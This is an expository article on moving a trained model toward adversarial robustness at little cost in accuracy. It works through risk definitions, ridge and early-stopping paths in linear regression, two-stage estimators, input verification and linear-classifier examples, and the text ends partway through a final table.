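# Moving a trained model toward adversarial robustness while keeping its accuracy

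## The problem: an accurate model that is easy to attack

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Ordinary training does not account for this. A learner (an algorithm that picks one model from a family of candidates) searches for the parameters with the lowest average error on labelled examples, assuming that later inputs will resemble them. The resulting model, called the *ordinary fit*, can be right about almost every new input and still be wrong about nearly all of them after changes that would not affect a person's answer.

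Even very simple models can be accurate but easy to attack. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model adds up weighted pixel values and checks the sign of the total, and it got 1.6% of the test images wrong. They then shifted every pixel by a quarter of the distance between black and white, in the direction that most increased the classifier's error, and the error rate rose to 99%. People can still read digits altered this much. Neural networks are no more robust by default. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that recognized 99.2% of handwritten digits, and a simple attack cut that to 6.4%.

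In both cases the attacker changes only the inputs, and only at prediction time. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this evasion, as opposed to poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. Only evasion matters here, because the defender has clean data and a model trained on it in the ordinary way. The defender wants another model that is nearly as accurate and much harder to attack. In practice, defenders usually start from a model that is easy to attack, since nearly all widely used pretrained models in public repositories are non-robust, according to Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*.

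The search for such models is older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game. They started with a filter that ignored the spammer, worked out the spammer's easiest disguise against it, and then derived the best filter against that disguise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that barely visible changes could make deep image classifiers fail, and coined the term "adversarial examples". According to Biggio and Roli's 2018 survey, *Wild Patterns*, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to see what the networks had learned, not looking for a security hole. Goodfellow and colleagues made the attacks fast enough to use during training, and the stronger version that Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017 became the usual defence, known as *adversarial training*.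 At each step, the algorithm alters the training inputs to maximize the current model's loss, then updates the model on the altered inputs. Ngnawé and colleagues still count adversarial training and its variants as the most successful empirical defences.

### Two risks and a budget

Write $\theta$ for a model's parameters and $L(\theta, x, y)$ for its loss on an input $x$ with correct label $y$. The *standard risk* is the average loss on unaltered inputs. The *adversarial risk* is the average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each input:

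$$SR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta, x, y)], \qquad AR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then $1 - SR$ is the *standard accuracy* and $1 - AR$ is the *robust accuracy*. The attacker can leave the input unchanged, so the adversarial risk is never below the standard risk.

The *attack budget* $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only with a norm, which measures the size of a change. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attacker may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate it in a few pixels or spread it across many. Mądry and colleagues used $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.3 for handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 8 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small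 colour photographs, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

These definitions assume that the correct label stays the same everywhere within the budget, which is false for large budgets. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust to such an attack. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attacks of increasing strength instead of relying on one budget, because the model that is most accurate on unaltered data may become less accurate than others as the attacks get stronger.

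### Measured and proved robustness

Nobody can compute the maximum in a neural network's adversarial risk exactly, except in small cases, so researchers approximate it with attacks. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the model completely and can follow the gradient of its loss. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, returning to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes the changes against another model and hopes that they carry over. They often do. Szegedy and colleagues found that the same altered images could fool networks with different architectures, and even networks trained on separate data.

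The measured accuracy depends heavily on the choice of attack. The table gives the accuracy of two adversarially trained networks from Mądry and colleagues.

| Inputs | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| White-box, one step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| White-box, strongest projected gradient attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest transfer from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |
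| Strongest transfer from an ordinarily trained copy | not reported | 85.6% |

A direct attack on the CIFAR-10 network takes away almost half of its correct answers. Changes designed to fool an ordinary network barely affect it, so testing with those changes alone would make it seem robust.

Every attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it. NIST reports that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences, and cites one team that bypassed 13 of them. *Certified robustness* gives a lower bound by proving that no change within the budget can flip the model's answer. Randomized smoothing, which takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of the input, can provide such a proof but tends to reduce accuracy. Formal verification of the network can also provide one, but it takes a great deal of computation.

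### Splitting the error in two

For classification, the damage an attacker can do has a simple form. Take two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a model that computes a score $f(x)$ and predicts its sign. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero. Suppose the model fails on some input under attack. Either it was already wrong before the attacker did anything, or it was right and some allowed change pushes the input across the boundary. No input can fall under both descriptions, so the probabilities add:

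$$\underbrace{\Pr[\text{wrong under attack}]}_{\text{robust error}} = \underbrace{\Pr[\text{wrong unaltered}]}_{\text{standard error}} + \underbrace{\Pr[\text{right, but within } \varepsilon \text{ of the boundary}]}_{\text{attack exposure}}.$$

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) base their analysis on this identity in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* and call the last term the boundary error. *Attack exposure* is a more informative name here, because a defender can hope to remove this part without making the model less accurate. It is at least 92.8 percentage points (99.2 minus 6.4) for the ordinary digit network above, and at least 9.5 for the adversarially trained one, based on the strongest attack in the table.

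### Why a linear score is easy to move

How vulnerable a model is depends on how far an attacker can move its score. For a linear score $w \cdot x + b$, this can be calculated exactly. The margin $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive when the model is right. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the margin to $m + y\,w\cdot\delta$, so the attacker wants to make $y\,w\cdot\delta$ as negative as the budget permits.

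With a per-feature limit, the attacker can treat each feature separately. The best choice is $\delta_i = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, and the margin falls by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. With a Euclidean limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the attacker should push straight against $w$, with $\delta = -y\,\varepsilon\, w/\|w\|_2$, and the margin falls by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Both are cases of one rule:

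$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\big(w \cdot (x+\delta) + b\big) = m - \varepsilon\|w\|_*, \qquad \|w\|_* = \max_{\|u\| \le 1} w \cdot u.$$

The quantity $\|w\|_*$ is the *dual norm* of $w$. The attack exposure of a linear classifier is the share of inputs whose margin is positive but no larger than $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. Shrinking $w$ and $b$ together does not reduce this share, because the margins shrink by the same factor as the dual norm, so the defender needs margins that are large relative to the dual norm.

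The rule also explains why a model can withstand random noise and still fail under attack. A digit image has 784 pixels. If the 784 weights are equal in size and have a Euclidean length of 1, each has size 1/28 and their $\ell_1$ norm is 28. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.25 can then lower the margin by 7. Randomly moving each pixel up or down by 0.25 typically shifts the margin by only about 0.25, because the changes mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in general this way. They argued that tiny changes add up across many inputs, and that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to make them vulnerable.

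Different limits on the attacker call for different weights. If the limit is on the total change summed over all features, the dual norm is the largest single weight, so the defender should spread the weight evenly. Designers of spam filters had intuitively reached much the same conclusion before 2010. According to Biggio and Roli, they evened out the weights so that a spammer would have to change more words.

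For nonlinear models, the exact formula becomes a bound. If the score changes by at most $B$ per unit of input change ($B$ is the score's Lipschitz constant), then no attack within the budget can move it by more than $B\varepsilon$, and any input with a larger margin is provably safe. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) replaces the budget with $B\varepsilon$ to get a more workable problem. But if the estimate of $B$ is loose, the bound certifies very few inputs as safe.

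### The search as an optimization problem

Let $\hat\theta$ be the ordinary fit and let $\tau$ be the *accuracy tolerance*, the amount of standard performance that the defender will give up. The defender's problem is then

$$\min_\theta \; AR(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad SR(\theta) \le SR(\hat\theta) + \tau.$$

The constraint on accuracy matters because minimizing robust error alone can favour a classifier that ignores its input. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label switches every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels has no standard error, but an attack can push any input across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is 50%. Allowing accuracy to fall by only a few percentage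 points rules out the second classifier.

Solving the problem for every $\tau$ traces out the *trade-off curve*, the best robust performance available at each level of standard performance. In practice people more often minimize a weighted sum, as Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, do:

$$\min_\theta \; AR(\theta) + \lambda\, SR(\theta), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

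The weight $\lambda$ sets how much adversarial risk must fall for the defender to accept an extra unit of standard risk. At $\lambda = 10$, it must fall by at least ten units. Very large weights lead back to the ordinary fit, and at $\lambda = 0$ the defender minimizes only adversarial risk. For classification errors, the decomposition turns the sum into $(1+\lambda)$ times the standard error plus the attack exposure, so even at $\lambda = 0$ an ordinary mistake counts as much as an exposed input. With TRADES, the training loss that Zhang and colleagues built on the same decomposition, the defender can weight the robustness term more freely.

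Any solution of the weighted problem also solves the constrained one if the tolerance is set to the standard risk that solution gives up, because a model with lower adversarial risk and no higher standard risk would have had a smaller sum. Conversely, when both risks are convex functions of the parameters, as they are in linear regression, varying $\lambda$ recovers the trade-off curve, as Javanmard and colleagues note. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, whose trade-off curve may have a dent. No weight will find the models inside the dent, although a constraint could.

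The constraint is also easier to use in practice, because a defender usually knows how much accuracy they can give up but not what the weight $\lambda$ should be. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) starts from the constrained problem and makes the weight a variable of the optimization. Its guarantees assume, among other things, a sufficiently expressive family of models.

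### What "nearby" means

The constraint requires the model's accuracy to be close to that of the ordinary fit. The models that meet it form the *near-optimal set*, or Rashomon set. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress that these models can rely on different features and draw different boundaries. But "nearby" could also mean having similar parameters or similar predictions, and these are separate properties.

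Suppose every input has a label $y = \pm 1$ and two features, $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = 0.01y$. The classifiers $\mathrm{sign}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{sign}(x_2)$ are both perfect on unaltered data, but changing each feature by at most 0.02 can flip every answer of $\mathrm{sign}(x_2)$ and none of $\mathrm{sign}(x_1)$. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles. Models with close parameters can also behave very differently. With a single feature, weights of 0.001 and −0.001 are nearly equal but give opposite answers on every nonzero input.

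Two models agree on every input they both get right, so they disagree on at most the sum of their error rates. If they are wrong on 2% and 3% of unaltered inputs, they disagree on at most 5% of them. If each is wrong on 30%, the limit is 60%, which is too loose to be useful. Neither limit applies to altered inputs, so the defender hopes to change the model's predictions on those while keeping its accuracy on unaltered ones.

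A real network shows the same pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues compared digit classifiers trained with and without attacked inputs. Training on attacked inputs reduced standard error from 0.94% to about 0.8%, and error under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also changed the weights a great deal. The 17.9% figure probably makes the network look more robust than it is, since Mądry and colleagues later found that training on one-step attacks with a large budget gave no protection against projected gradient descent.

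## Linear regression: an exact path from the ordinary fit to a robust one

For linear regression with Gaussian data, a little algebra gives the whole path from the ordinary fit to the most robust model, and the accuracy lost at each point along it. The outcome is now a number instead of a class, and the loss is the squared error. The inputs $x$ have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the outcome is $y = x\cdot\theta_0 + w$, where $w$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. With unlimited data, least squares recovers $\theta_0$, so $\theta_0$ is the ordinary fit. The attacker sees $x$ and $y$ and can then move $x$ by any $\delta$ of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$.

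### The adversarial risk in closed form

For a model $\theta$ and an input $x$ with target $y$, the error before the attack is $e = y - x\cdot\theta$. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the error to $e - \delta\cdot\theta$. The attacker can make $\delta\cdot\theta$ any number between $-\varepsilon\|\theta\|$ and $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$, and does best by pushing the error as far from zero as possible, which makes the loss $(|e| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|)^2$.

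To average this over inputs, note that $e$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

$$s^2 = SR(\theta) = \sigma^2 + (\theta-\theta_0)^\top \Sigma\,(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The average of $|e|$ is therefore $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and expanding the square gives

$$AR(\theta) = s^2 + 2\varepsilon\|\theta\|\,s\sqrt{2/\pi} + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2.$$

Javanmard and colleagues proved this for uncorrelated features with equal variances. *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) extends it to any covariance and any attack norm, with the dual norm in place of $\|\theta\|$. The Gaussian assumption affects only the factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$. The factor is different for other error distributions with the same variance, but it never exceeds 1.

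### Why the first steps cost so little

The ordinary fit minimizes standard risk, so the slope of the standard risk there is zero. Suppose the defender shrinks every weight by a fraction $t$, from $\theta_0$ to $(1-t)\theta_0$. Standard risk rises by $t^2\,\theta_0^\top\Sigma\theta_0$, which is tiny for small $t$. The length of the weight vector falls in proportion to $t$ itself, and for small $t$ the adversarial risk falls by about

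$$2t\,\varepsilon\|\theta_0\|\left(\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} + \varepsilon\|\theta_0\|\right).$$

As long as there is some noise and some attacker, the ordinary fit is never the most robust model. A small step from it toward the robust fit improves robustness in proportion to the step's size, but the loss of accuracy grows only with the square of that size, so the first small gain in robustness loses almost no accuracy.

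Uniform shrinking is usually not the best move, though. The adversarial risk depends on the model only through $s$ and $\|\theta\|$, and it increases with both. Among all models with the same standard risk, the most robust is therefore the one with the shortest weight vector. Finding it means minimizing $(\theta-\theta_0)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta_0) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2$ for some penalty $\lambda \ge 0$, and the solution is

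$$\theta(\lambda) = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\,\theta_0.$$

This is ridge regression, a standard way of shrinking weights. If the features are uncorrelated, it multiplies the weight of a feature with variance $v$ by $v/(v+\lambda)$, so the features that vary least lose the largest share of their weight. As $\lambda$ grows from zero, the model traces the best possible trade-off between standard and adversarial risk, until $\lambda$ reaches the value with the lowest adversarial risk. Beyond that, both risks increase.

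### A worked example

Take two uncorrelated features with variances 1 and 0.01, true weights (1, 3), noise variance 1 and a budget of 0.5.

| Model | Weights | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | (1, 3) | 1.00 | 6.02 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | (0.99, 1.50) | 1.02 | 3.28 |
| Second weight set to zero | (1, 0) | 1.09 | 2.17 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.127 | (0.89, 0.22) | 1.09 | 2.06 |
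| Ridge, λ = 0.25 | (0.80, 0.12) | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| Ridge, λ = 1.0 (lowest adversarial risk) | (0.50, 0.03) | 1.34 | 1.86 |
| All weights zero | (0, 0) | 2.09 | 2.09 |

The second feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move it by five standard deviations. It explains only 0.09 of the variance in the outcome, but its weight contributes 9 of the 10 units in $\|\theta_0\|^2$. Dropping the feature raises standard risk by 9% and cuts adversarial risk by almost two thirds. Ridge reduces adversarial risk slightly more for the same increase in standard risk, by keeping a little of the second weight and shrinking the first.

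Most of the reduction in adversarial risk comes early. The first 0.02 increase in standard risk lowers adversarial risk by 2.74, while the increase from 1.12 to 1.34 lowers it by only 0.11. The last row shows again why the defender needs an accuracy constraint, since a model that ignores the inputs has a lower adversarial risk than the model (1, 0).

If both features have variance 1 and nothing else changes, the ordinary fit still has a standard risk of 1.00 and an adversarial risk of 6.02, because neither number depends on $\Sigma$ when $\theta = \theta_0$. But the second feature now explains most of the variation in the outcome, and dropping it would raise standard risk to 10. At a standard risk of 1.09, the lowest possible adversarial risk is 5.52, reached at about $0.905\,\theta_0$. The same increase in standard risk therefore reduces adversarial risk by only 0.50, compared with 3.96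 when the variances were unequal. A large gain in robustness for a small loss of accuracy requires directions that the attacker can exploit but that contribute little to prediction.

### Two-stage estimators

In practice, the defender knows neither $\theta_0$ nor $\Sigma$. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) proposes estimating both by any ordinary method, then plugging the estimates into the ridge formula with the $\lambda$ that minimizes the estimated adversarial risk for the given budget. The second step requires only the two estimates, not the training data, so a defender who already has an ordinary fit can start from there.

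Their main analysis measures errors against the noiseless value $x\cdot\theta_0$ instead of the observed outcome $y$. This changes the behaviour near the ordinary fit. Without noise, $s$ is just the distance from $\theta_0$ (measured through $\Sigma$), and it grows in proportion to the size of the move. Leaving $\theta_0$ then has a first-order cost too, and the ordinary fit stays optimal up to a threshold budget of

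$$\varepsilon_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\frac{\|\theta_0\|}{\sqrt{\theta_0^\top\Sigma^{-1}\theta_0}}.$$

In the example with unequal variances, the threshold is about 0.084. Above a second threshold, about 1.20, the best model has all coefficients equal to zero. At a budget of 0.5, $\lambda$ is about 0.20 under the noiseless definition and about 1.0 under the definition with noise. Using the smaller penalty when the outcomes are noisy gives an adversarial risk of 2.00, close to the optimum of 1.86.

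The right definition depends on what the attacker knows. According to *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025), measuring error against the true function amounts to assuming that the attacker acts without seeing the future outcome. The same paper shows that, for absolute errors, an attacker who sees the outcome can add at most the average size of the noise to the error. Xing and colleagues report that the definition based on the noisy outcome has similar properties and the same lower bounds.

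Their guarantee assumes Gaussian inputs, a covariance matrix whose eigenvalues stay bounded and away from zero, and a signal that is not negligible next to the noise. Write $p$ for the number of features, $n$ for the number of training examples and $R$ for an upper limit on $\|\theta_0\|$. If $p$ is small enough relative to $n$, then no estimator can guarantee a mean squared distance from the best robust model below some constant times

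$$\frac{p}{n}\max(\sigma^2, R^2).$$

The two-stage estimator built on least squares and the sample covariance achieves this rate, so it is *minimax optimal*, meaning that no method has a smaller worst-case error by more than a constant factor. The bound stays positive even without noise. Ordinary regression would then recover $\theta_0$ exactly, but the robust model also depends on $\Sigma$, which the defender still has to estimate. Estimating $\Sigma$ requires no labels, so extra unlabelled inputs reduce this part of the error.

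A better first stage usually gives a better robust model. In one simulation, Xing and colleagues used 200 training examples with 300 features, of which ten mattered. With a budget of 1 and a known covariance, the lowest possible adversarial risk was 0.78. The two-stage estimator had a risk of 0.99 when it started from the lasso, which sets many weights to zero, and 2.71 when it started from least squares. The lasso's advantage depends on its assumption that many features don't matter. With 300 examples and 50 features that all mattered, starting from the lasso gave a lower risk than starting from least squares at a budget of 0.5 (0.63 against 0.85), but a slightly higher one at 0.8.

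### The trade-off curve and what finite data add

Javanmard and colleagues computed the trade-off curve for features with equal variances, where every model on it is a shrunken copy of $\theta_0$. Let $\omega$ be the weight on standard risk in the weighted sum $AR + \omega\,SR$, to keep it apart from the ridge penalty $\lambda$. Setting the gradient of the sum to zero gives

$$\lambda = \frac{\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon A\sqrt{2/\pi}}{1 + \omega + \varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}/A}, \qquad A = \frac{s}{\|\theta(\lambda)\|}.$$

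Both sides depend on $\lambda$, so one guesses a value, computes $A$, updates $\lambda$ and repeats. No linear model can do better than the curve, since it assumes unlimited data and computation.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) finds the corresponding curve for correlated features and a stronger attacker. The budget limits the typical size of the changes across all inputs, so the attacker can make larger changes where the model's error is already large. The adversarial risk becomes $(s + \varepsilon\|\theta\|)^2$, which is the earlier formula without the factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and the solutions are again ridge models. Larger budgets made the curve longer. As the correlation between features increased, both risks of the most robust model first rose and then fell.

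With finite data, the ordinary fit may not lie on the trade-off curve. Javanmard and colleagues studied adversarial training that minimizes the average of $(|e_i| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|)^2$ over the training examples. They let $n$ and $p$ grow together at a fixed ratio and showed that both risks can then be computed by solving an optimization problem in five variables. Simulations with 1,000 features closely matched the predictions. With fewer examples than features, training against a small or moderate attack lowered standard risk. Least squares overfits in that regime, and the shrinkage that protects against an attacker also reduces overfitting. With ten examples per feature, there was almost no benefit, and increasing the attack budget used in training soon raised standard risk. As the number of examples per feature grows without limit, adversarial training can reach every point on the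 optimal trade-off curve.

So adversarial training may improve both robustness and accuracy when data is scarce, but it sacrifices some accuracy when data is plentiful. This fits the view of adversarial training as a form of regularization. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) finds that it sometimes gives nearly the same solutions as methods that shrink the weights, and in practice it has the advantage that one can set the budget without knowing the noise variance. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends ideas from the linear case to kernel regression, which can fit curves.

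The connection also holds step by step during training. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent that trains on an attacked version of each new example. With many features, the risk evolves, up to constant factors, like that of ordinary gradient descent with a ridge penalty and a learning rate that both adapt during training. If training converges, it ends at a ridge solution. But it is harder to tune than ordinary least squares because, even without noise, no constant learning rate guarantees that every step brings the model closer to the most robust one.

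Part of this result carries over to more flexible regression models. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, measured the worst error over all inputs and showed that a procedure built from an optimal ordinary estimator also achieves the best possible rate under attack. But the starting estimator needs more than good average accuracy. Some estimators fit every noisy training label exactly and still have the best possible rate of average error, because they deviate from a good fit only in narrow spikes around the training points. An attacker can move an input onto a spike. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved that the adversarial risk of every estimator that fits the training data exactly includes an extra term, the average over inputs of the largest squared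 noise among the training points within the attacker's reach. More data puts more training points within reach, so it can make these estimators less robust.

### Stopping gradient descent early

Ridge regression is not the only way to keep the weights short. Suppose gradient descent starts from zero and minimizes the ordinary squared error. With very small steps and unlimited data, the model at time $t$ is

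$$\theta(t) = \left(I - e^{-t\Sigma}\right)\theta_0.$$

It learns high-variance directions first and low-variance directions last, much as ridge keeps high-variance directions and shrinks low-variance ones. In the example with unequal variances, the model at $t = 0.7$ has a standard risk of 1.34 and an adversarial risk of 1.86, matching the best ridge model to two decimals. By $t = 3$, standard risk has fallen to 1.09 and adversarial risk has risen to 2.11. At $t = 100$ they are 1.01 and 3.88. Training to convergence lowers standard risk by only another 0.01 but raises adversarial risk to 6.02.

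*Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023), a companion to their paper cited above, proves that for Euclidean attacks of any budget, some model along the path has an adversarial risk within a factor of 1.6862 of the optimum. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the best model on the path is optimal. The proof shows that stopping at time $t$ is about as good as ridge with a penalty proportional to $1/t$. The theorem uses the noiseless definition and assumes that data is unlimited and that the defender stops at the right time, which depends on the budget. To use early stopping, a defender who has only the finished model would need a saved earlier version or a new training run, whereas the two-stage estimator can start from the finished model.

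The result depends on the attack being Euclidean. Scetbon and Dohmatob give a counterexample with two features of variance 1 and true weights $(1/\sqrt{m}, 1)$, where $m$ is large. The attacker can move the first feature by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$ but the second only by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{m}$. The first feature has almost no predictive value and is much easier to attack, so the defender should drop it. This gives the model $(0, 1)$, which has a standard error of only $1/m$ and whose predictions the attacker can hardly move. But gradient descent learns both features at the same relative speed because their variances are equal, so every model on its path is a scaled-down copy of the true weights. The adversarial risk of these models stays above a positive constant, while the optimal adversarial risk goes to zero as $m$ grows.

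Rescaling the features to match the attack before training fixes this example, and restores the factor of 1.6862 for every attack norm of this weighted Euclidean kind. In effect, each feature gets its own learning rate. For other norms, finding a suitable rescaling can be hard, so Scetbon and Dohmatob also offer a two-stage estimator. The first stage again estimates $\theta_0$ and $\Sigma$. The second minimizes

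$$\left(\sqrt{(\theta-\theta_0)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta_0)} + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\right)^2$$

with the estimates in place of the true values. This is the noiseless adversarial risk with $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ replaced by 1. The replacement inflates the risk by a factor of at most $2/(1+\sqrt{2/\pi}) \approx 1.1124$, so the resulting model is within that factor of the optimum for any norm, plus an estimation error that vanishes as the estimates improve.

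If the attacker has a separate limit on each feature and the features are uncorrelated, the second stage moves each weight toward zero by an amount inversely proportional to its feature's variance, stopping at zero. If two features have variances of 1 and 0.01, the second feature's weight would move a hundred times as far as the first's, unless it reached zero sooner.

### Any norm, with a limit on lost accuracy

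Dohmatob and Scetbon add an accuracy tolerance. The argument for the shortest weight vector carries over to any attack norm, with length measured in the dual norm. The candidates are the models that minimize

$$(\theta-\theta_0)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta_0) + \lambda\|\theta\|_*^2.$$

The paper gives a simple rule for choosing $\lambda$. Without a limit on standard risk, the rule sets $\lambda = \varepsilon^2$. With a limit, it starts from the same value and, if the standard risk is too high, reduces $\lambda$ until the risk just meets the limit. The resulting adversarial risk is within a factor of 1.80 of the optimum, because $2ab \le a^2 + b^2$ implies that the middle term of the adversarial risk is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the sum of the other two. In the worked example, the rule without a limit gives $\lambda = 0.25$ and an adversarial risk of 1.97, about 6% above the minimum. Limiting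 the standard risk to 1.02 reduces $\lambda$ to about 0.01 and raises the adversarial risk to 3.28.

Dohmatob and Scetbon call the accuracy loss at $\lambda = \varepsilon^2$ the "free lunch" threshold, although the defender still gives up that much accuracy. The theorem shows that giving up more than the threshold cannot improve robustness by more than a constant factor.

They then ask when the true model is already robust. They rank the uncorrelated directions in the data by variance and assume that both the variances and the squared true weights fall off as powers of the rank $k$. If the squared weights fall faster than $1/k$, the length of $\theta_0$ stays bounded however many features there are, and the true model is robust to small Euclidean attacks up to a constant factor. If they fall as $1/k$ or more slowly, the length grows without limit as features are added. Small attacks then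 ruin every sufficiently accurate model, though less accurate models can withstand them. Simulations with 10,000 features matched these results. As least squares received more data, its adversarial risk approached that of the true model, which is robust only in the first case.

Attacks with a separate limit on each feature can do similar damage even when every feature has variance 1. Suppose the true weights are $1, 1/2, 1/3, \ldots, 1/d$. They sum to roughly $\log d$, so an attacker who can move each feature by $1/\log d$ can shift the prediction by about 1, and this budget shrinks toward zero as $d$ grows. Dropping most of the small weights reduces accuracy only slightly, because the sum of their squares is small, but it removes most of the attacker's effect on the prediction.

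### Checking an input instead of moving the model

All these methods change $\theta$, but a defender can also leave the model unchanged and restrict the attacker. In *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017) considered a forecaster who has published a fixed linear model and can independently verify one of its inputs, such as the price on a particular day. The attacker knows which input the forecaster will verify and can alter only the others.

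Let the forecasts be $Mx$, where $x$ is the vector of inputs and $M$ is a matrix. If the attacker adds $\alpha$ to the inputs, the forecasts change by $M\alpha$ for any $x$. If $\alpha$ has Euclidean norm at most $c$, the largest possible squared change is $c^2$ times the square of $M$'s largest singular value. More general quadratic losses and attack budgets only add a weighting matrix on each side of $M$. Verifying an input removes its column from $M$, so the forecaster can compute the worst case for every possible check and choose the check that makes it smallest.

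One example uses prices on Wednesday and Thursday to forecast Friday and Saturday. Each forecast is 1.5 times the previous day's price, minus the price from the day before that. With a budget of 1 and neither price verified, the worst-case loss is about 6.9. Verifying Wednesday's price reduces it to 3.8, and verifying Thursday's reduces it to 3.25.

On ten futures markets, Alfeld and colleagues fitted models that used five days of prices to forecast the next seven. The best single check cut the worst-case loss by between 78% (Russian ruble) and more than 97% (silver). In every market, the best day to check was the most recent one, which also had the largest weight in the model. Across 10,000 randomly generated models, however, checking the day with the largest weight was optimal only 55% of the time, and checking the latest day only 49%. In 24% of the models, neither was optimal.

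These percentages are not comparable with the reductions in adversarial risk above, because the loss here is the change in the forecast caused by the attacker and leaves out the error the model would have made anyway. The defence also limits the attacker without moving the model, so it does not reduce accuracy, but it works only if the forecaster can verify the input. In the two-feature example with unequal variances, verifying the second feature and keeping the ordinary fit would leave the attacker with a single weight of 1 to exploit. Adversarial risk would fall from 6.02 to 2.05, and standard risk would stay at 1.00. Deleting the feature instead gives an adversarial risk of 2.17 and a standard risk of 1.09. Alfeld and colleagues point out that the same calculation can also compare candidate models, though a defender who used it that way would be moving the model.

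## Linear classifiers and two-layer networks: what can be proved about the move

Classification also has a case that is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose that two classes are equally common and that inputs with label $y = \pm 1$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If a linear classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, its margin $y\,w\cdot x$ is Gaussian with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. The prediction is right when the margin is positive, so

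$$\text{standard accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $t$. An attacker who can move each feature by up to $\varepsilon$ lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. That shifts the mean of the margin but not its variance:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

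Suppose two uncorrelated features have means $\mu = (1, 0.1)$ and standard deviations 0.5 and 0.05, and an adversary can shift each feature by up to 0.15. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu = (4, 40)$.

| Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 40), the ordinary fit | 99.8% | 69.0% |
| (4, 20) | 99.6% | 85.8% |
| (4, 10) | 99.2% | 92.0% |
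| (1, 0) | 97.7% | 95.5% |

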